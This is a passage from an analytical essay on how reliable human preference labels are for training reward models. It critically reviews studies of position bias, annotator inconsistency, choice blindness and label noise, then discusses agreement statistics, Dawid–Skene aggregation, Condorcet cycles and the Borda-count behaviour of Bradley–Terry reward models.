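However, a perfectly consistent judge would produce similar results, because the better of two bad responses can be worse than the worse of two good ones. Suppose each prompt has two responses, and the quality of all four is drawn independently from the same distribution. The winner on the first prompt is worse than the loser on the second when the first prompt has the two worst responses. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the worst two, so this happens one time in six, or 17%. With an error rate of 10% in each of the three judgments,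 the first prompt's winner would lose to the second prompt's loser 29% of the time. In the study, it lost 27% of the comparisons, excluding ties.

Comparisons across prompts are still useful because only they can show whether the scores for one prompt are too high relative to another's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding five points to the score of every response to the chili prompt would not change the predictions for that prompt. But comparisons across prompts may be harder to make. When comparing summaries, two people agreed 62% of the time across prompts and 69% within a prompt, although the gap was only about one point for dialogues. The researchers also warn that people may judge the prompts rather than the responses. For example, someone comparing an answer about fried rice with an answer about stealing a neighbour's wifi may disapprove of the second request.

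### Order and instructions

Position can affect people's choices even between identical items. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. The effect should be smaller when people compare two clearly different responses, because differences in quality also influence their choice.

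Most projects put each response on a random side. This prevents position bias from favouring one response overall, but makes the bias look like error. Suppose an annotator picks the left-hand response in 20% of pairs, whatever it contains, and otherwise follows a true preference. The preferred response is on the left in half of that 20%, so the bias produces the wrong label in 10% of all pairs. Swapping the sides on a retest would change the answer in 20% of pairs.

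Language models can have a much stronger position bias. In the study by Bansal, Dang and Grover, GPT-3.5 had to pick a winner from each pair twice, once in each order. The team recorded a tie if the model's choice changed with the order, and 47.1% of pairs were ties.

A developer can also change the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short routes taken by a vehicle in a grid game. Each move took away one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. People could judge a route by the points earned so far or by how good the vehicle's decisions were. For example, a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal might do better on points, while one heading straight for the goal makes better decisions. The researchers tried to steer people towards one criterion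 or another without changing the points for any outcome.

To do this, they showed some participants the relevant score for each route, trained others to apply a criterion, and changed only the wording of the question for the rest. The first two methods made people's choices follow the intended criterion closely. Wording had a weaker effect, which was significant only for certain criteria in certain settings. When trained participants had to apply what they had learned in a new game, their choices did not follow one of the criteria at all. The researchers suspect that the task was too tiring.

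These results show that people with the same information about what is valuable can give different labels, depending on the criterion they apply. But people who follow a rule they have just learned are answering a different question, so the experiment is stronger evidence that instructions affect labels than that preferences are unstable. In a grid game, researchers can also calculate which route each criterion favours, which they can't do for advice to a tenant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most comparisons for language models concern a single response rather than a series of decisions, and that the criteria they studied largely agree in that case. Text has its own competing criteria, such as ease of reading and completeness, but the game doesn't show how much rewording the question would affect people's use of them.

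### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help trafficking children.

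Ghafouri and colleagues used an embedding model to find pairs of items that should have received similar scores. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, with 1 being a perfect match. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

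Both figures are less striking than they sound. Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the changes in score, and they took a change that large to be more than ordinary noise. But if the changes follow a bell curve, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, whatever caused them. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In nearly all the others, the person saw different responses to the same prompt and may well have had good reason to score them differently.

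The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool in which the prompts, but not necessarily the responses, were alike. In that pool, the inconsistency rate was 54% for prompts with a similarity of at least 0.60 and 55% for prompts that matched exactly. The rate probably reflects mainly differences between the responses, because a measure of how people react to similar content should have fallen as the content became more similar.

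The best evidence is the 44 cases in which a person gave very different scores, 35 points apart on average, to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand into four types.

| Type | Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
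| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

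These labels are interpretations, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose them partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but that result is almost inevitable if one assumes that nobody has preferences about greetings. An accidental slip on the slider would probably be labelled a non-attitude if the prompt was a greeting and a constructed preference if it was a political question.

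There are also simpler explanations for some of the scores. In four of the paper's nine PRISM examples, one of the scores is exactly 50. Some people may have left the slider in the middle or used the midpoint to mean "nothing to judge". The sample is also small, and one person's reaction to "Hello" probably accounts for three of the 25 non-attitudes, because three scores for the same greeting make three pairs. Because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent cases, the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are or give an error rate.

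Non-attitudes probably do exist in annotation, and they are likely when annotators compare greetings. They do little harm there, because if everyone picks at random between two adequate greetings, a reward model will reasonably learn that the two are about equally good. Non-attitudes matter more when they dilute other people's preferences. If 70% of annotators prefer A and the other 30% choose at random, A wins 85% of comparisons, and the remaining 15% can be mistaken for a minority who prefer B, even though nobody does.

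The participants in PluriHarms also don't appear to have answered at random. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's other 50 ratings were off by 19.6 points on average. When they showed it all participants' average ratings instead, its predictions were off by 25.4 points. Part of the improvement may come from some people's tendency to give higher scores overall, but that tendency is also stable.

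### Reworded prompts

No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with pairs of similar prompts. Only seven pairs passed the similarity threshold. One researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs were the same request in different words, and that the other four pairs each had one prompt that was more harmful than the other.

For the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a participant rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the equivalent request 0. Ghafouri and colleagues took such differences as evidence that people had constructed their judgments from the surface wording.

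A framing effect should also move the average, and only one pair shows this. The first reactor prompt, which mentioned ignoring alarms, had an average rating of 79.6, and the second, which mentioned maximising power output, had 64.7. Another pair consisted of requests for instructions on reverse-engineering an app, one on behalf of a security researcher and the other for someone studying penetration testing. Large differences were almost as common for this pair as for the reactor (22% and 24%), but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. People changed their scores in both directions about equally, which is what noise would produce. The third pair was about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. Nearly everyone considered both prompts harmless, so few scores differed.

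The reactor prompts may not be equivalent either. "Maximise power output" could sound like a legitimate goal for an operator, whereas ignoring alarms does not. A participant who read them this way would have been responding to a difference in meaning. A test of framing needs many more pairs, and several people should judge whether the versions are equivalent before anyone rates them.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, but the results are hard to reconcile. Average scores moved by 17.7 points across two reworded pairs, yet only two participants (about 13%) changed any score by 15 points or more. Those two would have had to move from one end of the scale to the other to produce that average.

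For the four pairs in which one prompt was supposed to be worse, 7.9% of people's scores went clearly in the wrong direction. Ghafouri and colleagues interpreted these scores as non-attitudes because, they argued, no coherent view of harm could explain them. In one of these pairs, both prompts asked how to gain a child's trust online, one about younger children and the other about teenagers. Most participants gave both a similar score, which the researchers counted as marginally inconsistent. But someone who rates both requests 100 because they find both appalling is being consistent.

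### Removing inconsistent annotators

The most quoted result in the paper is that leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This part of the study uses a different definition of inconsistency, which involves neither repeated nor reworded prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they then calculated

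$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of random sets of the same person's ratings}} .$$

The ratio is near 0 if someone scores all prompts on a theme similarly, and near 1 if their scores vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. The researchers treated a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences.

But prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues generated 11 versions of each original prompt, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and selected prompts from across that range. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 would have a ratio near 0 for that theme, while someone who distinguishes a question about prevention from a request for methods could have a ratio near 1, even if they would give the same scores next month. People may therefore do worse on this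 measure because they read the prompts carefully. The measure also varied more between themes (a variance of 0.036) than between people (0.008), as one would expect if it depended mainly on which prompts a theme contained.

On average, people with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than people with ratios above it. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. A simpler explanation is that people who judge by topic give high scores even to mild prompts about alarming subjects, which raises their average and reduces the variation within each theme.

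The limit at the top of the scale may also help explain why strict annotators seem more consistent. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts on a severe theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five on a mild theme at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict annotator sees the same differences but adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100, so their scores for the severe theme are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The inconsistency ratio for that theme is 0.38 for the lenient annotator and 0.17 for the strict one. On the mild theme, however, the strict annotator's ratio is higher, at 0.53 against 0.38, because the ceiling reduces the overall variance but not the spread of the mild scores. The ceiling could therefore explain why strict people seem more consistent only if severe themes carry enough weight in the average. Repeating the analysis without the prompts that many people rated near 100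 would help test this explanation.

The published 18.6% figure appears to combine two tests, including one that removed the more consistent annotators. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 changes, and 28 out of 150 is close to the published figure.

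Removing half of the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, because PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the majority. The paper doesn't compare its filter with random removal, so even the 11.3% can't all be attributed to inconsistency. Since the filter mostly removes lenient people, it would change verdicts even if every rating were a sincere and stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

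### Choices that people don't remember making

In a *choice blindness* experiment, the experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose with the one they rejected. In the original version, which used photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps. Wu tried this with 50 annotators, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They explained some of their choices on a separate page, which normally showed only the response they had selected. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the one they had selected as better.

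The participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and many defended a choice they hadn't made. One participant had picked an explanation of how the name "morning star" came to refer to Lucifer. The next page instead showed a response that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu argues that annotators' preferences are less stable than RLHF assumes. But failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the first choice was random, because noticing depends on memory. Ines might prefer the short answer to the long one every time she compares them, but forget within a minute which one she picked. She would miss the swap even though her error rate is zero. An annotator with a good memory would catch every swap, even after choosing by coin toss. To find out whether a choice was random, an experimenter has to offer the same pair again, which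 Wu lists as future work.

The explanations suggest that many participants remembered something of their original choice. Seven language models classified the explanations in two rounds, and Wu checked the first round's results by hand. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the participant didn't report a swap but described the response they had originally chosen. For example, one person praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the response they had picked. Another 42 explanations (21.0%) described the substitute, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match with either. When participants didn't report the swap and their explanation could be matched to a response, it matched the original choice 62% of the time.

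Some people may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not selected this response, so criticism of the substitute did not count. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that unreported detection makes no difference to a developer, who sees only the labels, but an ordinary project would have correctly recorded the choice participants made before the swap.

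Wu's tests with language models also suggest that detection depends on what the judge can look up. Fifteen models compared two responses and were then told that they had preferred the one they had rejected. When their first answer included their reasoning, nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When it contained only the choice, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

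Choice blindness suggests that people can't always report the reasons for their choices accurately, so written explanations are weak evidence about why an annotator chose a response. It may also change what people want. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face later. Wu's finding that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time is more informative about the reliability of the labels. If everyone had the same preferences and the same error rate, the error rate would have to be about one third to produce that level of agreement, although sincere differences in preference could explain some of the mismatches.

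### Random and targeted label errors

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, by randomly reversing between 10% and 50% of the HH-RLHF training labels. The smaller model's accuracy in predicting the original labels of new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of training labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Wu warns that developers who monitor only accuracy will miss the damage.

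The Bradley–Terry model predicts most of this. As with errors in choosing between bets, reversing fewer than half the labels shrinks a majority but can't overturn it. If people prefer A 80% of the time and 30% of labels are reversed, A still wins 62% of the time, and the difference in scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49. For close pairs, the difference should halve when a quarter of labels are reversed, which lies between Wu's two results. A smaller gap in scores therefore makes the model's predictions less confident, as they should be when labels are less reliable, without changing which response ranks higher.

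Random errors still do some harm when data are limited. Reversing 10% of the labels changed which response the smaller model scored higher in 11% of test pairs, and reversing 30% changed it in 20%. Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the selected responses with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection improved these scores. With 50% reversed, the selection was no better than a random pick, even though the faulty reward model's own scores for the selected responses kept rising as the number of responses grew. No method could have done better with those labels, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which response is better.

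Errors that depend on the pair can be worse. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, but this time chose either the pairs with the largest difference in scores or those with the smallest. Reversing the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact and changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of test pairs, while reversing the closest pairs almost destroyed the signal and changed its choice on 40%. This is surprising because labels on evenly matched pairs should contain the least information. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns.

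Wu considers this pattern realistic because language models were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak. However, Wu called a preference weak if it disagreed with the human label, which doesn't show that the model was close to indifferent. The experiment with people did not measure how strong their preferences were. More importantly, annotators who can't tell two responses apart would get about half of those pairs wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them. If annotators guessed on the closest 30% of pairs, only 15% of all labels would be reversed, and the errors within those pairs would mostly cancel out. Annotators would get nearly every close pair wrong only if a consistent bias, such as a preference for the longer response, decided their choice when the responses were similar in quality.

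## When do conflicting labels come from people who differ?

Suppose two annotators judge the same pair of responses, each with an error rate of 0.20. If they prefer the same response, their labels match 68% of the time, just as one person's would on a retest. If they prefer different responses, their labels match only when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens 32% of the time. The overall agreement rate a therefore depends on the error rate e and on s, the share of cases in which two annotators prefer the same response:

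$$a=s\,[1-2e(1-e)]+(1-s)\,2e(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s=\tfrac12+\frac{a-\tfrac12}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the HH-RLHF data, reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. If each labeler errs 20% of the time, this implies that a researcher and a crowdworker preferred the same response in 86% of cases and different responses in the other 14%. That 14% could arise if both groups had the same mix of views, with opinion evenly split on 28% of pairs or a 7.5% minority on every pair. It could also arise if the members of each group agreed with one another, but the researchers judged some pairs by a different standard.

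The 0.20 comes from the memory study, in which ten people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have been more careful or less careful than those ten people, and the result depends heavily on how careful the crowdworkers were.

| Error rate | Agreement between people with the same preference | Shared preferences implied by 63% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% |
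| 0.10 | 82% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 77% |
| 0.20 | 68% | 86% |
| 0.245 | 63% | 100% |

The interval for the error rate in the memory study ran from 0.13 to 0.32, which allows anything from real differences in 26% of cases to none. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If everyone picks the longer response when unsure, this shared bias raises agreement and hides real differences. The formula also misses differences that occur mainly on difficult pairs, because high error rates there push agreement towards 50% whatever people prefer.

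An error rate from one project can't be assumed to hold in another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3% of the time. Two labellers who share the same preferences and each err independently on 20% of comparisons would agree 68% of the time. Both reported figures are higher, so these labellers must have had error rates below 20% even if error caused all their disagreement.

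### How near-ties change the answer

Annotators may have no real preference between two similar responses. Suppose they guess on a fifth of pairs, agreeing half the time, and have an error rate of 0.20 on the rest. Overall agreement of 63% then requires 66% agreement on the rest, which implies that they share a preference in 95% of those cases. If they guess on 28% of pairs, the implied share reaches 100%, so guessing and error alone could explain the data.

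This calculation assumes that 0.20 is the error rate on pairs where people have a preference, but the retest that produced the figure probably also included near-ties. Near-ties reduce people's above-chance agreement with themselves and with others by the same proportion. If they were equally common in both datasets, the estimate would stay at 86% but apply only to pairs on which people have a preference. With near-ties making up 28% of pairs, people would then have opposite preferences in about 10% of all cases, rather than 14%.

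Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured how often people have no preference. They had 33 students on a computer science course label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair and "none" as an option. The students chose "none" 20% of the time. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and picked opposite responses on 19%. On the other 22%, only one of them had a preference. If the form had forced a choice and students without a preference had chosen at random, the two would have agreed on about 66% of pairs, close to Anthropic's 63%.

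The same students also rated each response separately, at a different time. Two students' ratings favoured opposite responses on 14% of pairs, but a single student's ratings also contradicted that student's own choice on 12% of pairs. Much of the conflict between two people therefore looks like the inconsistency of one person. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs with the strongest disagreement were mostly different in the two formats. They concluded that the format matters more than the pair, but random error would also produce this difference, especially with only two judgments per item.

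Near-ties may matter less in Anthropic's data. The company dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference, so if the 63% figure covers only the remaining pairs, it excludes many near-ties.

### Reasons for disagreement

An agreement rate measures how often annotators disagree, but not what they disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied individual labels from two datasets whose publishers had previously released only combined ones. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference. They called a pair divergent if annotators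 disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

Error alone could produce these figures. If four annotators have the same preference and an error rate of 0.20, at least one of them will dissent on 59% of pairs. If we ignore ties and the rule about slight preferences, an error rate of 0.12 would be enough to produce dissent on 39%.

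Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of divergent pairs and found ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
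| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual errors and defective output | 14% | 24% |

For example, in one pair the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53. The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error.

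The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The "errors" class mostly covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which one annotator may miss or take less seriously than another. Missing an invented fact is a mistake by the annotator, but there is no separate class for clicking the wrong button. The researchers were looking for plausible reasons after the fact, and nearly any two responses differ in length or format. If Ines clicked on the full guide by accident, a reader would probably attribute the disagreement to length. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A useful control would be to have them classify pairs without knowing which ones had divided annotators. If they cited length just as often for pairs on which everyone agreed,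 length would not explain the disagreement.

Better evidence that annotators differ comes from pairs where two annotators each found a different response significantly better. These made up 15% of the MultiPref test set and 12% of the HelpSteer2 test set. Annotators who were unsure between two similar responses would rarely disagree this strongly, but one of them could still have misclicked or overlooked a factual error.

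Standard reward models do not distinguish divided votes from unanimous ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority label for each MultiPref pair. The model gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning when no annotator had opposed the majority, 80% for divergent pairs, and 82% for divergent pairs with strong preferences on both sides. Language models acting as judges named a winner about as often in divergent pairs (74%) as in pairs with high agreement (73%).

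The Bradley–Terry model can represent a divided vote by giving both responses similar scores. But a majority label is the same whether the vote was 4–0 or 3–1, so training on majority labels discards information about how divided the vote was. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual label instead, the model became less confident overall, but its average confidence was still about the same for pairs with high agreement (67%) as for divergent ones (66%). It had apparently not learned to predict from the text which pairs would divide people. This is a problem if the divisions reflect taste, but random slips would produce the same result because they leave no trace in the text.

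### When a minority view counts as error

Some methods of combining labels assume that disagreement is error. The best known comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which aims to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the correct entry. Its model assumes that each item has one true label and that each observer's probability of giving each answer depends on that label.

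The algorithm first estimates the true labels, usually by majority vote, and then estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with those labels. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. For factual questions, this can work much better than a simple majority because two careful annotators can outvote three careless ones.

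Suppose ten annotators compare a short response with a long one many times, with the short response on a random side. Seven prefer the short one and three the long one, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. The algorithm will treat the short response as correct and estimate error rates of 10% for the seven and 90% for the three. An annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, so the algorithm counts each minority vote for the long response as evidence for the short one, at odds of 9 to 1. The more consistently the minority express their preference, the higher the probability the algorithm assigns to the majority's answer.

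The effect also spreads to other pairs. If the three annotators differ from the majority on only 30% of pairs, their estimated error rate is 34%. Each of their votes then has less than a third of the weight of anyone else's, even on whether a response contains a factual error, where they are just as accurate as the other seven.

The method is sound when each item has one true label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that developers should decide whether this holds for each task before they choose how to treat disagreement. If annotators disagree about how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, at least one of them has miscounted. People who disagree about whether a text is sexist may be drawing on different experiences and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll would keep that disagreement in the data. They add that even subjective tasks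 contain some error, so keeping every label doesn't solve the problem. Comparing chatbot responses often involves both kinds of judgment, since one response may be less accurate but better suited to the reader.

### Asking annotators to check their own labels

A more direct way to find mistakes is to show annotators their earlier work. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI* on natural language inference, where people decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items, giving one or more labels per item and a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had given it rejected all their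 own reasons for it.

According to one text, Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert local people. The statement to be judged was that the Jesuits helped to convert them. One annotator had answered that this followed from the text, giving the reason "the speaker does not understand". Neither the text nor the statement mentions a speaker, so the reason probably belonged to another item. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who had written it. Another text gave a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement was that it could be as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for the label. Two of the other three accepted that reason, so a majority vote on the reasons would have missed the mistake.

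When annotators reviewed their own reasons, they rejected 11% of them. Removing these raised agreement on labels from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the reasons that most of the other annotators rejected instead raised it to 0.69, but this gain is partly circular, because deleting what other people reject is bound to increase agreement. Much of the variation survived self-review, with items still having an average of 1.5 different labels, compared with 1.8 before. The items came from a collection in which earlier annotators disagreed, so both error and variation may be less common elsewhere.

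An annotator may also reject an old reason because they changed their mind after reading someone else's, or accept it because they are repeating a mistake. The 11% is therefore not an error rate in the retest formula's sense.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to separate ambiguous items, stable differences between annotators and momentary lapses. Annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were roughly nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but their odds of later rejecting their own label were only 0.68 times as high. People who took an unusual view of an ambiguous item therefore tended to stand by it. The first result follows partly from the method, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

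Chew and colleagues concluded that the disagreement mainly reflected stable differences in interpretation. To test this, they modelled whether each annotator accepted each reason. If interpretations differed in this way, certain pairs of people should have regularly accepted each other's reasons, and the pairing should have explained more of the variance than the item. The variance between pairs was 0.23, while the variance between items was 0.94. The largest component, 1.16, came from how readily each person accepted anyone's reasons. These estimates rest on only four annotators, and a mixture of ambiguous items and differences in strictness explains the results at least as well as four distinct points of view. Chew and colleagues also warn that people may agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or have the same expertise.

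Developers could use a similar review for preferences. Ines would explain why she chose the short answer about the deposit, then judge her explanation a month later, alongside Tom's and Ruth's. If she rejected her own explanation, her label would probably be a mistake. If she still accepted it and Tom also found it reasonable, but both stood by their choices, they would probably have different preferences. Developers should be cautious about these conclusions, because many participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment defended a choice they had not made.

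### Three consistent people, one cyclic majority

Even if a review removed every mistake, the combined preferences of Ines, Tom and Ruth would still form a cycle.

| Comparison | Ines (A, B, C) | Tom (B, C, A) | Ruth (C, A, B) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| A or C | A | C | C | C |

This is Condorcet's paradox, which can also occur when the three rankings aren't equally common. If 45% of people have Ines's ranking, 35% Tom's and 20% Ruth's, the three majorities are 65%, 80% and 55%. With only these three rankings, a cycle occurs whenever each is held by less than half the population. An error rate of 0.20 would shrink the majorities to 59%, 68% and 53%, which still form a cycle. The pooled choice rates also can't be used to tell whether three groups each have a fixed ranking or everyone switches between all three, as Nadia does.

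Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, count a reward as representing the majority if it scores one response above another whenever most people prefer it. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. When there is no cycle, a developer can set each response's reward to the number of other responses it beats by majority. Majority preferences can meet this condition and still violate the stricter Bradley–Terry model.

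Liu and colleagues then argue that cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. Their first result assumes that each labeller independently has a random strict ranking, with all rankings equally likely. For three or more labellers and n responses,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. They also prove a version in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a weight $\lambda_i$. A labeller's top response is a random draw with probabilities proportional to the weights, the next is a similar draw from those that remain, and so on. The bound still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, but the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

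These cycles occur in the majorities of a fixed panel of labellers, and a much larger population may have none. In the version with weights, the share of the whole population that prefers i to j is

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores $\log\lambda_i$. A reward model could therefore represent this population perfectly. A small panel produces cycles because its majorities are sometimes wrong by chance. If one response has three times the weight of another, 75% of people prefer it, but the majority of a random panel of three will prefer the other response 16% of the time. Among enough responses, a few such accidents are bound to form a cycle. When all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair and there is no majority to represent.

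The bound also concerns only whether at least one cycle exists. With three labellers and equally likely rankings, a triple of responses has just a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic. A set of 100 responses contains 161,700 triples, so at least one cycle is practically certain, yet a reward function may still order most pairs correctly. The cycle may not affect the best response either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all.

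Independent random rankings also leave out most of what people's tastes have in common. Suppose everyone has an ideal length and likes a response less the further its length is from that ideal. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majorities then cannot form a cycle, however many options there are. Ines and Tom fit this description, but Ruth does not, because she likes the medium-length response least. Black's guarantee no longer holds if people care about two or more attributes, such as length and tone. How often real majorities form cycles therefore depends on how people's tastes are distributed, and the theorems are based on assumptions about that distribution.

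### What one reward model learns from a mixed crowd

A reward model gives every response a score whether or not a majority cycle exists. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score represents when labels depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator used, the day of the week and random error.

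They prove that the Bradley–Terry model then ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people choose an option over the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The model produces this ranking because its best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so options with more wins must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between random pairs and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

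The Borda count can rank another response above the one that most people prefer. If 60% of people rank the responses about the deposit like Ines (A, B, C) and 40% like Tom (B, C, A), it ranks B above A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A beats both of the others, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model will therefore score B highest, but it would have scored A highest if the developer had never sampled C, which hardly anyone wants. B may still be a reasonable compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. An equal error rate of 0.20 on every pair changes the averages to 56% for A, 62% for B and 32% for C, which leaves their order the same.

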